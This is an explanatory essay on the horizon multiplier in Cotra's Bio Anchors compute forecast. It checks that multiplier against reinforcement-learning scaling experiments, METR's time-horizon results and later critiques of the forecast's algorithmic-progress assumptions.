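H is the number of tokens' worth of data in one data point. It is 1 for ordinary text prediction, and a longer horizon increases training compute proportionally. For 3e14 parameters and H = 1, training takes about 1e31 FLOP, the same as Cotra's short-horizon median. The training data is 6e15 tokens, or 2e15 subjective seconds at 3 tokens a second. Cotra's own formula would give the same amount of data with a horizon of about three seconds.

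A longer horizon means a model takes more compute to train but no more to run, so the developer ends up with enough hardware to run more copies. The post estimates that the hardware used to train a model with 1e14 parameters for a year at H = 1 could then process about 200 million tokens per second. At H = 100, training in the same time would take a hundred times as much hardware, which could process about 20 billion tokens per second.

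This version counts data in tokens but still depends partly on human time. One of the post's examples sets H to an hour, which has to be converted to tokens before it can go into the formula. At the reading speed of 3 tokens a second, an hour is 10,800 tokens. At one token a second, close to typing speed, it is 3,600, and the training compute is a third as large.

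## Checking the horizon multiplier against experiments and AI progress

Training compute in Cotra's formula is proportional to the horizon length, H, so for a model of a given size, a horizon 1,000 times longer requires 1,000 times as much compute. The middle of her medium band (8.8 hours) is roughly 1,000 times the middle of her short band (32 seconds). Nobody can afford to test this on a network as big as the brain, but if the rule is right, it should hold in small networks too.

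### A test on handwritten digits

Hilton, Tang and Schulman ran a direct test at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). They trained networks of many sizes on three simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits.

Game scores don't rise smoothly with training. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. The researchers therefore rated each agent by the minimum compute needed to train a network of any size to the same score. On this measure, performance followed a power law in model size and amount of play, much as it does for language models.

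The digit task let them change the horizon and nothing else. At each step the network labels a random digit and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A label affects only its own reward, so the natural horizon is one step. The researchers lengthened it artificially by making the training algorithm credit each label with later rewards as well. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where

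γ = 1 − 2 ÷ (h + 1)

and h is the horizon. At h = 1, γ is zero and only the immediate reward counts. At h = 256, the longest horizon they tried, a reward 100 steps later still counts nearly half as much as an immediate one. It has nothing to do with the label, so it only adds noise.

They worked out that the noise in each parameter update has two parts. One comes from the task itself, and the other comes from misplaced credit and grows with the horizon. Averaging out twice as much noise (measured as variance) takes twice as much data, which gives:

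samples needed = a + b × h

The number of steps the networks needed to label 99% of digits correctly followed this line closely. The fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks. At very short horizons, the number of steps fell as the horizon grew. The researchers suspect that poorly tuned training settings caused this.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a task needs a million samples whatever the horizon, plus 2,000 for each step of horizon.

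| Horizon (steps) | Samples needed | One-step figure × horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 3 million | 1 billion |
| 1 million | 2 billion | 1 trillion |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1,000 trillion |

Lengthening the horizon from one step to 1,000 only triples the data required, while lengthening it from a million steps to a billion raises the requirement the full thousandfold. But measuring the data requirement at one step and multiplying by the horizon would still give an estimate 500 times too high at a billion steps.

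Cotra defines the effective horizon by how much data it takes to judge a change to the model, so a fixed part doesn't contradict her definition. In the invented task, a delay of 1,000 steps gives an effective horizon three times as long as a delay of one step does. People who set H equal to the delay itself, such as a year for a year-long project, will overestimate the compute unless the fixed part is negligible. Hilton and colleagues didn't know whether it is negligible for any realistic task.

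The games give some broader support for a multiplier. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on one-step digit labelling, but the two exponents were very similar, which is the pattern Cotra's formula assumes. Dota differs from digit labelling in many other ways, so the horizon may not explain the whole gap.

The measured exponents give weaker support to Cotra's α of 0.8, which implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.56. The measured powers ran from about 0.4 to 0.8, which correspond to α values from 1.5 down to 0.25. The researchers warn against taking these values literally and think it possible that careful measurement would give 0.5 in every domain, which would make α equal to 1. For a model with 3e14 parameters, raising α from 0.8 to 1 with K unchanged would increase the compute about 800-fold, almost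 as much as moving up a horizon band. A new fit would normally change K as well, which would offset some of this increase.

### When rewards are sparse

The digit task is unusually easy to learn from because it gives a reward at every step and the network never has to explore to find one. Cotra's effective horizon also covers sparse and noisy rewards, which Hilton and colleagues left out but thought could change the exponents as well as the multiplier. The fixed part reduces the compute needed for training below what the simple rule predicts, but sparse rewards could increase it.

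More recent experiments on language models suggest how much more training longer tasks need. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts and four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows from the facts. The model gets a reward of 1 for choosing that conclusion and no partial credit for progress on the proof. The researchers varied the depth of the proof and counted the training steps the model needed to reach 90% accuracy.

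The number of training steps grew as depth to the power 1.05 with only "if-then" rules, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. Adding "and", "not", "or" and "for all" raised the exponent to 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times the training. If depth increased a thousandfold, these exponents would imply about 1,400 and 60 million times the training. The experiments covered a far smaller range, so these last figures only illustrate how much the exponent matters.

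Proof depth differs from effective horizon. In the richer logics, a deeper puzzle also has more premises to check at once, so some of the extra training is needed because of difficulty rather than delay. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* by building tasks that had identical decision rules and reasoning and differed only in how many actions the agent had to take. Length alone made training severely unstable. The agents had more chances to go wrong, and it was harder to work out which earlier decisions had led to success or failure.

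*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) found cases in robotics where more data hardly helped. The four simulated tasks were moving a set of cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents learned from recordings of up to a billion steps, 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100%. Networks up to 35 times larger did better on some tasks but still didn't master them.

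The researchers traced much of the trouble to how these methods estimate the value of a position. Many update the estimate for one step using their own estimate for the next, so errors build up from step to step. To check this, the researchers built a "combination lock" with 256 to 4,096 positions, where one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. As the lock got longer, an algorithm that looked one step ahead got worse much faster than one that looked 64 steps ahead. Its estimates also had far larger errors, and neither a bigger network nor a lower learning rate reduced them much.

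Cotra's formula assumes that enough data can overcome a long horizon. For the one-step methods in these experiments, a thousand times more data often wasn't enough. They might succeed with still more data or much larger networks, but at that point it makes more sense to change the method.

### How far short training carries over

Changing the method worked well. Park and colleagues let the value estimates skip many steps at a time, and had one part of the agent choose intermediate goals for another part to reach. Combining these changes was the only method that made real progress on all four tasks using the same recordings, though it didn't reach 100% on all of them.

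Language-model agents benefit from similar changes. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested bundling several steps into one higher-level action and breaking the goal into subgoals. Both changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained with shorter horizons also did better on longer versions of the tasks.

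The order of the training examples matters too. Wang and colleagues used logic puzzles with "if-then" and "and" to compare training on gradually deeper puzzles with training on only the deepest ones. The gradual curriculum lowered the exponent from 2.36 to 1.33, so a proof ten times as deep takes about 21 times the training instead of 230 times.

Carry-over had limits in these experiments. Even the models that Wang and colleagues trained on the deepest puzzles did no better than guessing on puzzles about three times as deep. The limit was tighter in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), where a small language model learned to complete four-step workflows perfectly but completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none of the 16-step ones. Training directly on the longer workflows improved the results.

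A factor of two or three is small next to Cotra's bands, which each span a factor of at least 1,000. However, these were small models with narrow training, and a model trained on trillions of words has more prior learning to draw on. Epoch's researcher thought the horizon rule might hold for direct training on a single task even if it fails when training uses transfer and curricula, and suggested testing several training methods on the same task. The newer results fit that view reasonably well, and they mean that H depends on how researchers train the model as well as on the task.

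### Why METR's time horizon doesn't measure H

The best-known evidence about AI and long tasks is METR's time horizon, usually given as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, a pace that multiplies it by a thousand in just under six years. Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, described models' horizons as moving through the range of hours and about to reach a day. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

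METR's figure describes a finished model, while Cotra's effective horizon describes its training. You can't work out one from the other, because developers can reach the same ability with different mixtures of training.

Two hypothetical developers each train a model on a trillion data points that last one token each. One adds a million hour-long tasks and the other adds a billion. An hour of reading is 10,800 tokens, so the average horizon is about 1.01 tokens for the first developer and nearly 12 for the second. If both models can do a day's work, METR would give them the same time horizon, although their effective horizons differ by a factor of about 12.

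The amount of data in a task isn't a good guide to how long it would take a human either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of Vending-Bench, a test whose runs exceed 20 million tokens but involve only simple decisions. At reading speed, 20 million tokens is 77 subjective days. An agent can also make a task longer by failing and retrying, turning 20 necessary operations into 80.

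Alexander conflates the two kinds of horizon. He argues that since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, METR's results rule out Cotra's "seconds" anchor. But that anchor estimates the compute needed to train a brain-sized network with feedback every few seconds, and its median is 1e31 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about 1e25 FLOP, counting 6 FLOP per token for each of its 49 billion active parameters. That is about a millionth of the median, so the success or failure of such models can't rule out the anchor.

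If anything, METR's results support short horizons. Pre-training gives feedback at every token, and models built on it now do work that takes people hours or days. You would expect this if most of the necessary skills come from short data points, as some of the people Cotra consulted in 2020 believed. The results don't show that short data points are enough on their own, because developers also use reinforcement learning on longer tasks. To estimate H, you would need to know how many of those tasks they used and how long they were.

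### What went wrong with the forecast

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median from around 2050 to about 2040, according to Alexander, who thinks her current estimate is probably even earlier.

He blames the gap mainly on algorithmic progress, which lets researchers get the same result with less compute. Cotra assumed that it would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. She had said she spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She chose a lower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative model than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that progress at the frontier was much faster than on easy tasks like matching AlexNet.

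The assumed rate matters so much because it compounds. Alexander takes his figures from John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against Epoch AI data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. With the newer growth rates, Davidson's median moves from 2043 to 2030.

Those rates also determine how far an error in the horizon shifts the forecast. At 3.6-fold growth, a horizon 1,000 times too long delays the forecast by about five and a half years. At 10.7-fold growth, the delay is just under three years. Cotra's short and long medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is nearly 13 years at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. Alexander therefore goes too far when he says the differences between the horizon anchors are tiny compared with the twelve orders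 of magnitude that AI has to cross. He has a better case when he says that her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so that keeping only the one with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

The horizon multiplier H also overlaps with algorithmic progress. When researchers find a way to train on short subgoals instead of whole tasks, H falls, and so does the compute they need for the same ability. Cotra used the same horizon weights for every year, so some of the missing algorithmic progress may be better modeled as a fall in H.

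One critic replied to Alexander that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part of the forecast, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. Averaging several anchors cancels out errors only if each anchor is a sensible estimate. The critic doubted that the evolution anchor was, since it consists mostly of computation by nematode worms, and distrusted the other anchors as a result. This objection is close to Yudkowsky's, and it applies to both the 1e16 FLOP that Cotra assigns to each subjective second and the number of subjective seconds she thinks training needs.

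The critic also pointed to models that reason at length before answering, which sped up progress in a way that a forecast of training compute leaves out. Alexander regards this as a small departure from trend in a quantity Cotra wasn't measuring. In Cotra's terms, such a model spends more subjective seconds on each problem, but its FLOP per subjective second can stay the same.

Errors in Cotra's compute requirement are hard to separate from errors in her forecast of algorithmic progress using results alone, because she stated the requirement for 2020 algorithms. Suppose a transformative model were trained in 2026 with 1e28 FLOP. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, that training run would be equivalent to about 7e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, close to her short-horizon median. If they had improved 30% a year, as she assumed, it would be equivalent to only 5e28 FLOP, and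 that median would look 200 times too high.
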